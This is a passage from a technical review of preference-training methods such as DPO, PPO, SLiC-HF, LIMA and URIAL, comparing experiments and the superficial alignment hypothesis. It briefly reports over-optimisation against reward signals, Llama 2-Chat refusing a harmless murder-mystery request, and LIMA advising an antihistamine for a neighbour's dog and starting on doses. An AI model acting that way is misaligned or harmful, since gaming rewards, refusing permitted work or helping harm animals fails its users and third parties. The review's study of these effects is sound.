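The review experiment trained GPT-2-large, which has fewer than a billion parameters, to write positive endings to openings of two to eight tokens. An existing sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so the experiment needed no human judges. The model wrote four endings for each of 25,000 openings, and the classifier's scores determined which ending was preferred in each of the six possible pairs. Across 22 training runs with different settings and methods, DPO earned the highest reward at every KL divergence from the reference model. It beat even the PPO runs that were trained on the classifier's scores instead of those of a learned reward model.

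Those PPO runs used the true reward and had the same theoretical optimum as DPO, so their lower scores mean that PPO had not found the optimum. The team had tried to help PPO by normalising rewards, tuning the settings and using batches of 1,024 samples. The result shows that DPO was easier to optimise on a small, clean problem.

The summarisation experiment used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and the human preferences from OpenAI's earlier summarisation project. DPO and PPO started from the same SFT model. GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones at several sampling temperatures, which control how random the output is. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO won 57%, its best result. At high temperatures PPO fell to the level of the untuned GPT-J, while DPO declined much less. DPO's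 best win rate was also higher than that of best-of-*n*. Training the model to imitate only the preferred summaries did not significantly improve on the SFT model.

The team then applied both summarisers to news articles, which neither had trained on. With both summarisers sampling at temperature 0, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time, even though DPO had not used the extra unranked Reddit posts that PPO was trained on.

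In a human check, 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students, compared Reddit summaries. They preferred DPO (at temperature 0.25) to PPO (at 0) in 58% of 272 judgements. The margin of error is about 6 points, or a little more because pairs of volunteers judged the same summaries. GPT-4's results depended on the prompt. DPO won 47% of comparisons with PPO when the prompt asked only which summary covered the important points, and 54% when it also asked for concision. The team used the second prompt for the main evaluations because its results agreed better with human judgements.

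The human check also suggests the PPO baseline was not very strong. Volunteers preferred PPO to the SFT model it started from in only 57% of comparisons. InstructGPT's PPO-ptx model beat the SFT baseline 73.4% of the time, although on different tasks and with much larger models.

The dialogue experiment had no working PPO baseline. The team trained Pythia-2.8B, another open model, on single exchanges from Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 dialogues, the source of RAFT's HH-RLHF pairs. No SFT model existed for this dataset, so they trained one on the preferred responses. They tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model, so they used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO. DPO matched or beat best-of-128 with only one sample per answer, and it was the only computationally efficient method whose responses GPT-4 judged better than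 the dataset's preferred ones.

Some examples in the paper's appendix show why those judgements need care. When asked "what is 7 plus 2", the DPO model answered nine and then invented an "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 chose the dataset's preferred answer, which was 11. When asked how the United States entered the Second World War, the DPO model made up an alliance. A few outputs from a small model are weak evidence, but the made-up method and alliance are the kind of confident invention that Schulman hoped reinforcement learning would reduce.

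None of the three tasks tested the broad instruction following that OpenAI's customers wanted, and no model had more than 6 billion parameters. The experiments made a good case that DPO was a serious competitor to PPO as small teams were running it. Later comparisons would have to test whether DPO could also match well-tuned PPO.

### SLiC-HF

Another offline method appeared in the same month. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, used a simpler loss for each pair:

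$$\max\left(0,\;\delta-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right)$$

With $\delta=1$, the loss reaches zero once the chosen response is about 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. A second term trains the model to imitate a good summary, which keeps it near its starting point without keeping a copy of the SFT model in memory.

The Google team tested its method on the same Reddit summaries, but compared its results with outputs that OpenAI had released from its 6-billion-parameter PPO model, which avoided the risk of a badly tuned baseline. Human raters preferred the SLiC-HF summaries 66% to 34%, even though they came from a model with only 770 million parameters. Those summaries were somewhat longer, however, and at equal length the two models were roughly even. This version also used an 11-billion-parameter ranking model, trained on human preferences, to sort the policy's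 samples into pairs. The result is evidence against the need for PPO, but the method still uses something close to a reward model.

Zhao and colleagues also trained directly on the human-ranked pairs. The ranking model ranked the resulting summaries above the human-written references 83% of the time, compared with 45% for the SFT model and 52% for a model trained to imitate only the preferred summary in each pair. By this measure, most of the benefit came from contrasting good responses with bad ones. A weakness of the direct version was that its summaries kept getting longer during training, and the team used the ranking model to choose which checkpoint to keep.

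### Why the same optimum gives different models

DPO and PPO have the same best policy if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the comparisons cover every response, and both methods optimise perfectly. But a real dataset covers only a tiny share of possible responses, and DPO trains only on the responses in that dataset. PPO trains on new responses that the policy generates, applying its KL penalty to them and scoring them with a reward model, whose scores may be wrong.

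*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy case to show how DPO can go wrong. A prompt has three possible responses. One rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody rates C. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, any policy that also does so minimises the DPO loss. This includes a policy that writes each half the time and one that writes each 1% of the time and C 98% of the time. If the reference model gave each response a probability of one third, the second policy's KL divergence from it would be 0.99 nats. PPO penalises this divergence, so it would avoid that policy unless the reward model strongly favoured C.

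The 2024 team also used DPO and two related methods to train a small network on a single preference in an artificial sequence problem. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

Limited data also weaken the effect of $\beta$. Most pairs are labelled only once, so the chosen response wins every recorded comparison with the rejected one. Widening the gap between their log-probabilities can then always lower the DPO loss further, whatever the value of $\beta$. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Azar and colleagues argued in 2023 that a separately trained reward model restrains this tendency in practice, and that DPO loses this restraint by removing the reward model. They proposed identity policy optimisation (IPO), which aims for a fixed gap and penalises the policy for exceeding it.

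### When the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO often makes even the chosen responses less likely, an effect researchers call likelihood displacement. This can happen because the loss depends only on the margin. Log ratios of −1 and −6 give the same margin of 0.5 as the +2 and −3 in the worked example, but they leave the chosen response 37% as likely as it was before training.

The effect is common. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell on test data after DPO, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier papers on the effect. Researchers disagree about its cause and how much it matters.

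One explanation is that the two responses in a pair are too alike. Suppose a dataset contains two polite refusals of a dangerous request, and the rater preferred the first. Lowering the probability of the second refusal also lowers that of the first, because the model represents them similarly, and the lost probability may go to answers that comply. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) showed this happening when training a model to refuse unsafe prompts moved probability towards responses with the opposite meaning. The paper also introduced a similarity score for finding such pairs, and removing the highest-scoring ones prevented the failure.

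A second explanation is the "squeezing effect", in which pushing down an already improbable response also takes probability from other responses and moves it to the most likely one. Suppose a simple softmax model gives three outcomes probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. One large step of gradient descent against the third changes these to about 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The second outcome loses about half its probability even though the training did not target it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced this pattern in ordinary logistic regression and proposes weakening the push against a rejected response once it is very unlikely.

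DPO also raises the probability of the chosen response, which works against the squeeze. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one. With many pairs at once, updates for one pair also affected similar responses in others. The paper suggests this as a possible cause of the decline in the chosen response's probability.

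Some decline in the likelihood of the chosen responses is harmless and even unavoidable. Developers often train the reference model to imitate these responses, so they resemble its own samples. The average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the reference model's samples is minus a KL divergence, so it must become negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 paper found that win rates first rose as the chosen responses became less likely, and fell only after their likelihood had declined further. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) argues that instruction following calls for a policy that spreads its probability more widely, so learning involves lowering the probability of some responses that were previously the most likely.

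The decline is more worrying in mathematics, where few answers are correct and the lost probability is likely to go to wrong ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four studies in which DPO tended to hurt mathematics and reasoning. An early example is *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), which promoted a rival method. It found that both DPO and IPO, when trained on Anthropic's dialogue preferences, did markedly worse on mathematics problems and a test of common sense.

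An obvious remedy is to add an imitation term that keeps the chosen responses likely, much as InstructGPT mixed in pretraining text. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a model trained this way kept the implicit reward of the chosen responses between −0.072 and +0.052, while that of the rejected ones fell to −14.2. The model still got worse at tasks unrelated to the preference data, so something other than a falling probability of chosen responses must have caused the losses. The paper includes no run without the imitation term, so it is unclear how much the term helped. InstructGPT's PPO models also lost abilities during training, so the problem is not unique to DPO.

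### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO policies over-optimise even though DPO has no separate reward model whose score could rise while quality falls. The original paper reported a slight drop in performance late in dialogue training and suggested over-optimisation as a possible cause. The 2024 paper tested for over-optimisation in DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC-HF on Reddit summaries, using Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset.

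For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. When the policy was only weakly constrained to stay near the reference model, most runs peaked a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to PPO, $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, also fitted these win rates well, although a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about as well. In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues still cited this result as the counterpart of Gao's for methods without a reward model.

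The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost immediately. The problem was milder at 6.9 billion parameters, where IPO showed little or none of it. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting the loss for length changed where the decline occurred but did not prevent it.

DPO is harder to monitor than its simple loss suggests. The team measured how often each policy's implicit reward ranked pairs of responses as the raters had, and for DPO this accuracy was almost unrelated to the win rate. The training loss predicted the win rate no better. A DPO developer therefore has to generate responses and have people or another model judge them to know when to stop, even though training itself doesn't require generating any.

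Theorists were still looking for a version of DPO with better guarantees in 2026, when *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* appeared. One proposal, which the overview *Reinforcement Learning* describes as provably robust to over-optimisation, replaces the KL divergence with a chi-squared divergence. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between each response's new and old probabilities, whereas the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. A response that becomes 100 times as likely contributes 4.6 to the first average and 100 to the second, so the policy is penalised far more for concentrating on responses that the reference model rarely wrote.

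## The view that demonstrations and pretraining did most of the work

DPO and training on selected samples both avoid PPO, but they still depend on judgements of which response is better. A more radical view is that InstructGPT hardly needed those judgements. On this view, pretraining gives a model nearly all of its knowledge and skill, and a small set of good examples is enough to bring out an assistant's style. If this is right, OpenAI could have stopped after the first stage, and all four claims about what was essential are wrong.

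Zhou, Liu and colleagues named this view the "superficial alignment hypothesis" in *LIMA* (May 2023). They proposed that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, while alignment, meaning any training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with users. They inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

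### LIMA

To test the hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens in all. They used no reward model or reinforcement learning. The examples included 400 answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, 200 wikiHow articles, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 50 items from an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 responses themselves, in a uniform, helpful tone.

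Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses with those of five other models on 300 prompts, and GPT-4 judged the same comparisons.

| Opponent | Human judges: LIMA wins / ties / losses | GPT-4 as judge: LIMA wins / ties / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% / 21% / 26% | 64% / 19% / 17% |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 44% / 21% / 35% | 54% / 23% / 23% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% / 25% / 42% | 27% / 26% / 47% |
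| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% / 22% / 54% | 14% / 23% / 63% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% / 25% / 57% | 19% / 15% / 66% |

LIMA's lead over text-davinci-003 is the result most relevant to InstructGPT, because OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with PPO. The margin in human ratings is not large, and if the two models were equally good, a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about one time in twelve. The two also started from different pretrained models, so LIMA's lead may be due to LLaMA itself, just as its losses to Claude and GPT-4 may be due to those models' stronger pretraining.

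Of the models compared with LIMA, only Alpaca 65B started from the same pretrained model. It was trained on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, and it clearly lost to LIMA. This is good evidence that a small, carefully prepared set of demonstrations can beat a much larger, careless one. It is not evidence about the effect of preference training, because Zhou and colleagues did not add a preference stage to LIMA and measure the difference.

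The test also suited LIMA. One group of researchers wrote 200 of the training prompts and another wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and they acknowledge significant contact between the two groups. Of the 50 test prompts the team examined closely, 43 had a training example with a related format. LIMA failed 12% of those 50 prompts and, in a separate tally, 20% of 20 prompts with no related example, but these samples are too small to show much.

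Further experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model suggest why so few examples were enough. ChatGPT graded the model's responses from 1 to 6. The model averaged 3.83 when trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers, compared with 3.33 for unfiltered answers and 3.49 for wikiHow articles, which are well written but all answer "how to" questions. Increasing the filtered set from 2,000 to 32,000 examples did not improve the score.

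The team filtered the data partly by votes, taking Stack Exchange answers with a score of at least 10 and choosing Reddit examples from the most upvoted posts. More than half of LIMA's training set had therefore passed a human judgement of quality. LIMA needed no ranked pairs, but its demonstrations still reflected human preferences. In this respect it resembles FeedME, in which OpenAI's labellers picked the responses worth imitating.

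LIMA, which was trained only on single exchanges, was weaker in longer conversations. In 6 of 10 live chats it failed to follow a request within three exchanges. Adding 30 example dialogues to the training set reduced the failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46, which strongly supports the hypothesis.

LIMA did less well on safety. Its training set had 13 examples that partly or fully refused a request. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to stop it barking, the model recommended an antihistamine and began to discuss doses. Zhou and colleagues concede that LIMA is less robust than commercial models, since an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can produce a weak response. Training on graded samples might help, since LIMA was trained only on good responses.

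### URIAL

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, December 2023) used no fine-tuning. Its method, URIAL, places the same 1,011-token prefix before every request, consisting of a description of a helpful and honest assistant followed by three example exchanges. GPT-4 scored responses to 800 ordinary prompts on qualities such as helpfulness and factuality, using a scale of 1 to 5, and ChatGPT scored the safety of responses to 200 dangerous prompts.

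| Pretrained model | With URIAL | Tuned version from the same developer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |

Meta trained Llama 2-Chat on many human comparisons, yet URIAL matched its largest version with only three examples. People who compared the two on 100 prompts called 75.1% of comparisons ties, preferred URIAL in 16.5% and Llama 2-Chat in 8.4%. Some of URIAL's advantage may come from Meta's caution. For example, Llama 2-Chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, while URIAL offered ten.

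Prompting fell short of tuning on the smaller Llama 2 model, which scored 4.29 for safety with URIAL, against 5.00 for Llama 2-Chat. A longer prefix with eight examples raised this score to 4.97 but lowered every other score. Lin and colleagues conclude that prompting can replace tuning only when the pretrained model is strong, and say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need tuning.

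URIAL's results do not overturn InstructGPT's clear win over few-shot-prompted GPT-3. URIAL used later models, Llama 2 and Mistral, and a better-informed prompt. Lin and colleagues borrowed the prompt's description of the assistant from Llama 2-Chat and modelled its use of lists on ChatGPT, whose frequent use of lists they attribute to a reward model trained on human feedback. A strong pretrained model can evidently adopt a style people like once someone has written it into a prompt, but preference training was one of the ways developers learned which style people liked.

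*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) retested URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that had supplied only 8% of the prompts in URIAL's original test. URIAL was competitive on the first turn, but it matched the official tuned versions only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had already used. It did significantly worse than the tuned models on the second turn, perhaps because its prefix contains only single-turn examples. The original evidence that URIAL could hold a conversation was a single chat.

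### How few tokens change

Lin and colleagues also measured how much tuning changes a model's choice of tokens. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat answered 1,000 prompts, always writing its most likely token. At each position, the team gave the untuned model the same preceding text and checked where it ranked Llama 2-Chat's token. The untuned model ranked it first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The tokens outside the top three mostly expressed style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", while names and facts usually stayed the same. The two models differed most at the start of a response.

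This directly supports the hypothesis, but the percentages understate the change. The untuned model was always continuing text that the tuned model had written. If its choice differs at 22.3% of positions, and these differences are independent, the chance that it would write the same first ten tokens on its own is $0.777^{10}$, or about 8%. A single early token can also determine the rest of the response, as when a reply to a dangerous request begins with "Sorry" instead of "Sure".

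Nor does the measure reveal what reinforcement learning contributed. Two other models, tuned only by imitation, had similarly small shares of shifted tokens.

Researchers later found the same pattern in models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared four such models with their untuned versions on mathematics problems. Almost every token that training promoted was already among the untuned model's top five, usually at a point where that model was uncertain how to continue. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning selects among existing options and does not teach new capabilities. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) also found that training changes few token choices, mostly by reordering tokens that were already plausible under the untuned model, but that these changes were important to reasoning performance. It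 adds that the rare promotion of an unlikely token may matter too.

These results fit the first half of the hypothesis better than the second. Pretraining may supply nearly all the possible answers, but choosing well among them can determine whether the model's answer is correct, not just how it is formatted.

### What more examples improve

If examples only teach format, adding more should soon stop helping. *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning* (2023) found this pattern for general assistant abilities, which stopped improving after roughly 1,000 examples, but mathematics and coding continued to improve with more data.

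A fuller retest came from Scale AI, in Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that need several steps of reasoning. Accuracy $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

$$P\propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ depends on the model and task. With an invented value of $b=5$, each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by $2^{1/5}$, or about 1.15, so a model at 40% would rise to 46%. Such a curve cannot continue for ever, since accuracy stops at 100%, and it fitted instruction following less consistently than the reasoning tasks.

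GPT-4o then sorted the models' wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors largely stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew.

The same team also trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 examples from the task being tested. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, accuracy was 14.7% after training on LIMA's examples and 46.5% after training on the mathematics examples. GPT-4o, using LIMA's own judging prompt, preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-trained model's less than 1% of the time. But on the multi-step questions, it favoured the more accurate model. The mathematics result is a reason for caution about every win rate in this debate, including LIMA's, because a judge may reward an assistant's manner even when the answer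 is wrong.

The hypothesis also implies that fine-tuning adds little knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3's pretraining data ended. They fine-tuned two models on the events, the plain pretrained model and one that had first been trained on multi-step questions about older facts. On new questions that required combining an event with another fact, the plain model got 37% right and the other 55%. When they put the event in the prompt instead, the scores were 34% and 71%. Fine-tuning had therefore improved the models' ability to use new information, not only their style. But both models still often invented details of the events, which supports Schulman's warning about training a model to state facts it did not learn in pretraining.

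*A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Instruction Fine-Tuning* challenged the result for curated examples. With GPT-4 as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples beat one trained on LIMA's set by 46.3% to 28.3%. Either LIMA's careful curation was unnecessary or the judge favored long answers, but in both cases 1,000 examples were enough to produce a style that the judge favored.

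### A definition in bits

Part of the dispute comes from the vagueness of words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition that avoids them. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

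The measure is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target when it has access to the model. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra weights, so the measure puts LIMA and URIAL on the same scale. The hypothesis is then that, with a pretrained model, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance, but any program that reaches it gives an upper limit. For models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks tested, which were mathematics, translation and instruction following. But getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained could take megabytes or gigabytes. After further training by the developers, far shorter programs reached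 the same level. This evidence suggests that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that later training makes it much easier to reach.

The definition measures only the length of the finished program, not how hard it was to find. A short program might come from three handwritten examples or from months of reinforcement learning, so the hypothesis could be true under this definition even if PPO had been the only practical way to find the right program.

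OpenAI's set of human rankings was also small by this measure. There are about 7 million ways to rank nine responses, including ties, so one ranking carries at most 23 bits, and all 33,207 carry less than 100 kilobytes. That is far too little for a model to learn much about the world, but it may be plenty to learn which of its possible answers people prefer.

### The gap in InstructGPT

Contractors' preference for InstructGPT over its SFT baseline remains the strongest evidence against the view that demonstrations were enough. The baseline was trained on nearly 13 times as many demonstrations as LIMA, but contractors still preferred InstructGPT's responses 73.4% of the time. InstructGPT and the baseline both started from GPT-3, so a difference in pretrained models cannot explain the gap.

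Defenders of this view can point to the mismatch between OpenAI's demonstrations and its customers' requests, and to LIMA's experiments, which show how much the choice of examples matters. Settling the question would require a version of GPT-3 trained on a small, well-chosen set of customer requests, which neither paper includes. For now, better demonstrations might explain part of the gap, but there is no good reason to think they explain all of it.

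The gap is easier to reconcile with the claim that pretraining supplied the abilities. Contractors may have preferred InstructGPT for its tone, length and instruction-following, all of which GPT-3 could already produce in some form. Demonstrations can teach a model to answer a request instead of continuing it, and to use a recognisable format and tone, but they show less precisely which of several acceptable answers people like best.

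Demonstrations are also a poor way to teach a model when to rely on what it has learned. In one of LIMA's published conversations, the model writes about watching Neil Armstrong take his first step on the Moon. A few turns later, it writes a longer version of the same story and mistakenly has Buzz Aldrin step out first.

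## Whether the alternatives matched PPO in side-by-side tests

LIMA beat text-davinci-003 in human ratings, but the two models had different pretraining, so the result could not show what preference training adds. A fairer test applies every method to the same SFT model, using the same preference data. Researchers ran four broad tests of this kind in 2023 and 2024, on models of about 7 to 34 billion parameters. PPO generally did best in three and came last or next to last in the other.

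### PPO and selection, judged by people

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the test most like InstructGPT's own evaluation. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 10,000 of the Alpaca demonstrations and had it write two answers to each of 10,000 further instructions. Crowd workers picked the better answer in each pair, for about $3,000 in total, and these choices served as training data for the methods. Crowd workers then compared the finished models with text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions.

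PPO won 55.1% of these comparisons, best-of-*n* 50.7% and the SFT model 44.3%. (The paper gives *n* as 1,024 in one place and 16 in another.) Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so PPO clearly improved on the SFT model. Its lead over best-of-*n* is less certain, because a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about one time in thirteen if the two were equally good.

Training on selected samples did much worse than selection itself. Dubois and colleagues tested expert iteration, which amounts to one round of RAFT, on 20,000 new instructions. The resulting model won 45.7% of comparisons, barely more than the SFT model, so the training missed most of the benefit of best-of-*n*. The team suggests that a more complex algorithm such as PPO may help here. But the original RAFT runs took 10 to 12 rounds, so the result is stronger evidence against using a single round than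 against RAFT.

The team also tried a version of FeedME that trains the model to imitate the preferred answer in each pair. The resulting model won 37.9% of comparisons, fewer than the model it started from. The preferred answer may still be mediocre if the model that wrote both answers is mediocre, whereas OpenAI's FeedME kept only samples that labellers had given the top rating.

These results also bear on the view that most of the improvement came from demonstrations. Untuned LLaMA won only 6.5% of comparisons. Training on 10,000 demonstrations added about 38 points, and PPO added another 11. However, more demonstrations of the same kind did not produce the further gain that preferences did. A model trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples won 40.7%, slightly less than the one trained on 10,000.

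PPO needed careful tuning to reach its score. The team did most of this tuning in a cheaper simulation. Performance peaked 40 to 80 steps into a 390-step run, and then PPO began to over-optimise.

In the simulation, OpenAI models replaced the crowd workers. The team used 13 combinations of model and prompt, and flipped a quarter of the training labels at random to imitate people's inconsistency. The simulated ranking of methods agreed closely with the human one. DPO appears only in the simulated results, where it won 46.8% of comparisons, the same as PPO. Dubois and colleagues conclude that a reward model may be important, because FeedME and another imitation method did badly without one. Their DPO result is a counterexample, since DPO matched PPO without a separate reward model.

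### PPO and DPO on the same preferences

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that PPO outperformed DPO on real human preference data. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons and scored its answers with a public reward model that they had not used in training. The average score was 0.532 for the SFT model, 0.611 for DPO and 0.718 for PPO. GPT-4 judged PPO's answer better in 42% of direct comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and called the rest ties.

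The gap between DPO and PPO was much smaller when GPT-4 compared each method with the SFT model. It chose DPO over SFT by 53% to 16%, and PPO over SFT by 58% to 13%, so DPO achieved most of PPO's improvement. An iterative version of DPO, in which the model generates new answers, a reward model labels them as better or worse, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs, narrowed the gap further. It scored 0.678, and GPT-4 chose PPO over it by only 36% to 28%.

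PPO's largest advantage was on competitive programming problems. On the hardest set, CodeContest, the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model generated 1,000 samples per problem and could submit ten of them. It solved 15.2% of the test problems after SFT, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after DPO, when it wrote only meaningless fragments of code. A score of zero from a model that previously solved 15% suggests that the DPO run failed, so the result is weak evidence of how good DPO can be on code.

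The contest results are also less relevant to InstructGPT than they appear, because PPO's reward came from running each program against test cases, without a reward model or human rankings. They are evidence that online reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer. Even then, PPO's advantage depended on the model. On APPS, an easier set of programming problems, PPO raised the 34-billion-parameter model's score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 44.4%, but the 7-billion-parameter model scored 30.0% after SFT and 29.4% after PPO. The paper's abstract nevertheless claims that PPO surpassed other methods "in all cases".

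In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a smaller gap across a wider range of abilities. They trained TÜLU 2, a 13-billion-parameter SFT model based on Llama 2, separately with DPO and PPO on each of five preference datasets, using up to about 61,000 pairs. Eleven tests measured factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

PPO had a higher average score than DPO on all five datasets, but by only 0.1 to 1.2 points. On average, it scored 2.9 points higher on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. The two hardly differed on factual knowledge and instruction following. PPO also made models more likely to work through a problem step by step, which may explain the improvement in reasoning.

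On the best dataset, the average was 56.8 for the SFT model, 61.0 for DPO and 62.2 for PPO, so DPO gained 4.2 points over SFT and PPO gained 5.4. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the base, the averages were 61.3, 64.1 and 64.9. (These scores contradict a sentence in the paper that puts DPO ahead on Llama 3.) PPO needed three days on Google's TPU chips to gain the extra point or so, after ten hours to train the reward model, while DPO took nine hours in all.

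### How much each part of the recipe contributed

Ivison and colleagues changed one part of the recipe at a time, so their study is the most direct measure of how much each part matters. The table shows how each change affected the 13-billion-parameter model's average score across the eleven tests.

| What changed | Effect on the average score (points) |
|---|---|
| Preference data, from the worst of 14 datasets to the best, with DPO | +9.5 (51.5 to 61.0) |
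| Preference data, from the best human-labelled dataset to the best of all, with DPO | +2.9 (58.1 to 61.0) |
| Algorithm, from DPO to PPO, on five datasets | +0.7 on average, ranging from +0.1 to +1.2 |
| Reward model, from 13 to 70 billion parameters, with PPO | +0.6 (62.2 to 62.8) |
| Training prompts, with more mathematics and coding, with PPO | −0.3 to −0.7 |

The first row slightly exaggerates the importance of data. The best and worst of 14 datasets will naturally differ more than two algorithms do, and the worst dataset did badly mainly because of safety. It came from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers vote between two models' answers, and training on it cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. But the second row compares two respectable datasets, and the difference between them is still more than twice the largest difference between DPO and PPO.

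The best dataset, UltraFeedback, contains no human rankings. GPT-4 scored each response separately on several qualities, and the response with the higher average counted as the better one in each pair. The labels seemed to matter more than the responses. Training on 10,000 pairs written by strong, middling or weak models gave average scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively.

*AlpacaFarm* compared human and GPT-4 preference data more directly, and the human data did better. PPO won 55% of human comparisons when its reward model learned from crowd workers' choices and 50% when it learned from GPT-4's, against 44% for the SFT model. Training on GPT-4's choices therefore produced about half the improvement that training on crowd workers' choices did. This is compatible with Ivison and colleagues' result, which looks like evidence that human preference data were unnecessary. Their datasets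 differed in prompts and responses as well as labellers, and many of their tests have answers that a program can check. *AlpacaFarm* measured which answers crowd workers liked, so it is not surprising that training on crowd workers' choices helped.

The larger reward model helped surprisingly little in PPO, given how much it helped in best-of-16 selection. Ivison and colleagues first tested their reward models by best-of-16 selection on tasks with long answers. Selection with the 13-billion-parameter reward model improved the SFT model's average by 5.8 points, and selection with the 70-billion-parameter one improved it by 10.3. But when they used the larger reward model for PPO, the overall average rose by only 0.6, mostly because the score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, rose from 53% to 58%.

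Best-of-16 with the larger reward model scored 67% on the same mathematics test, 9 points more than PPO. On AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares answers to open-ended requests, PPO led 26.7% to 22.4%. So PPO did not achieve all the improvement that its reward model made possible, and a developer willing to generate 16 samples per answer would have done better on mathematics with best-of-16 than with PPO.

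Unlike DPO, PPO can train on prompts without ranked responses. When the team ran PPO with the larger reward model on prompts from GSM8K's training set, the model's score on the GSM8K test rose from 46% to 62%. But mixing more mathematics and coding prompts into UltraFeedback's already varied set slightly lowered the overall average. InstructGPT's 31,144 unranked customer prompts may therefore have helped mainly because they resembled the requests on which contractors later judged the model.

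### Replacing PPO with a simpler algorithm

The comparisons with DPO test whether online reinforcement learning was needed, but not whether the algorithm had to be PPO. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) tested this by keeping the reward model and replacing PPO with older, simpler algorithms. One was REINFORCE, from 1992, which treats the whole response as a single action and changes its probability in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. The paper's version uses the average reward so far in training as the baseline, so it doesn't need a value function.

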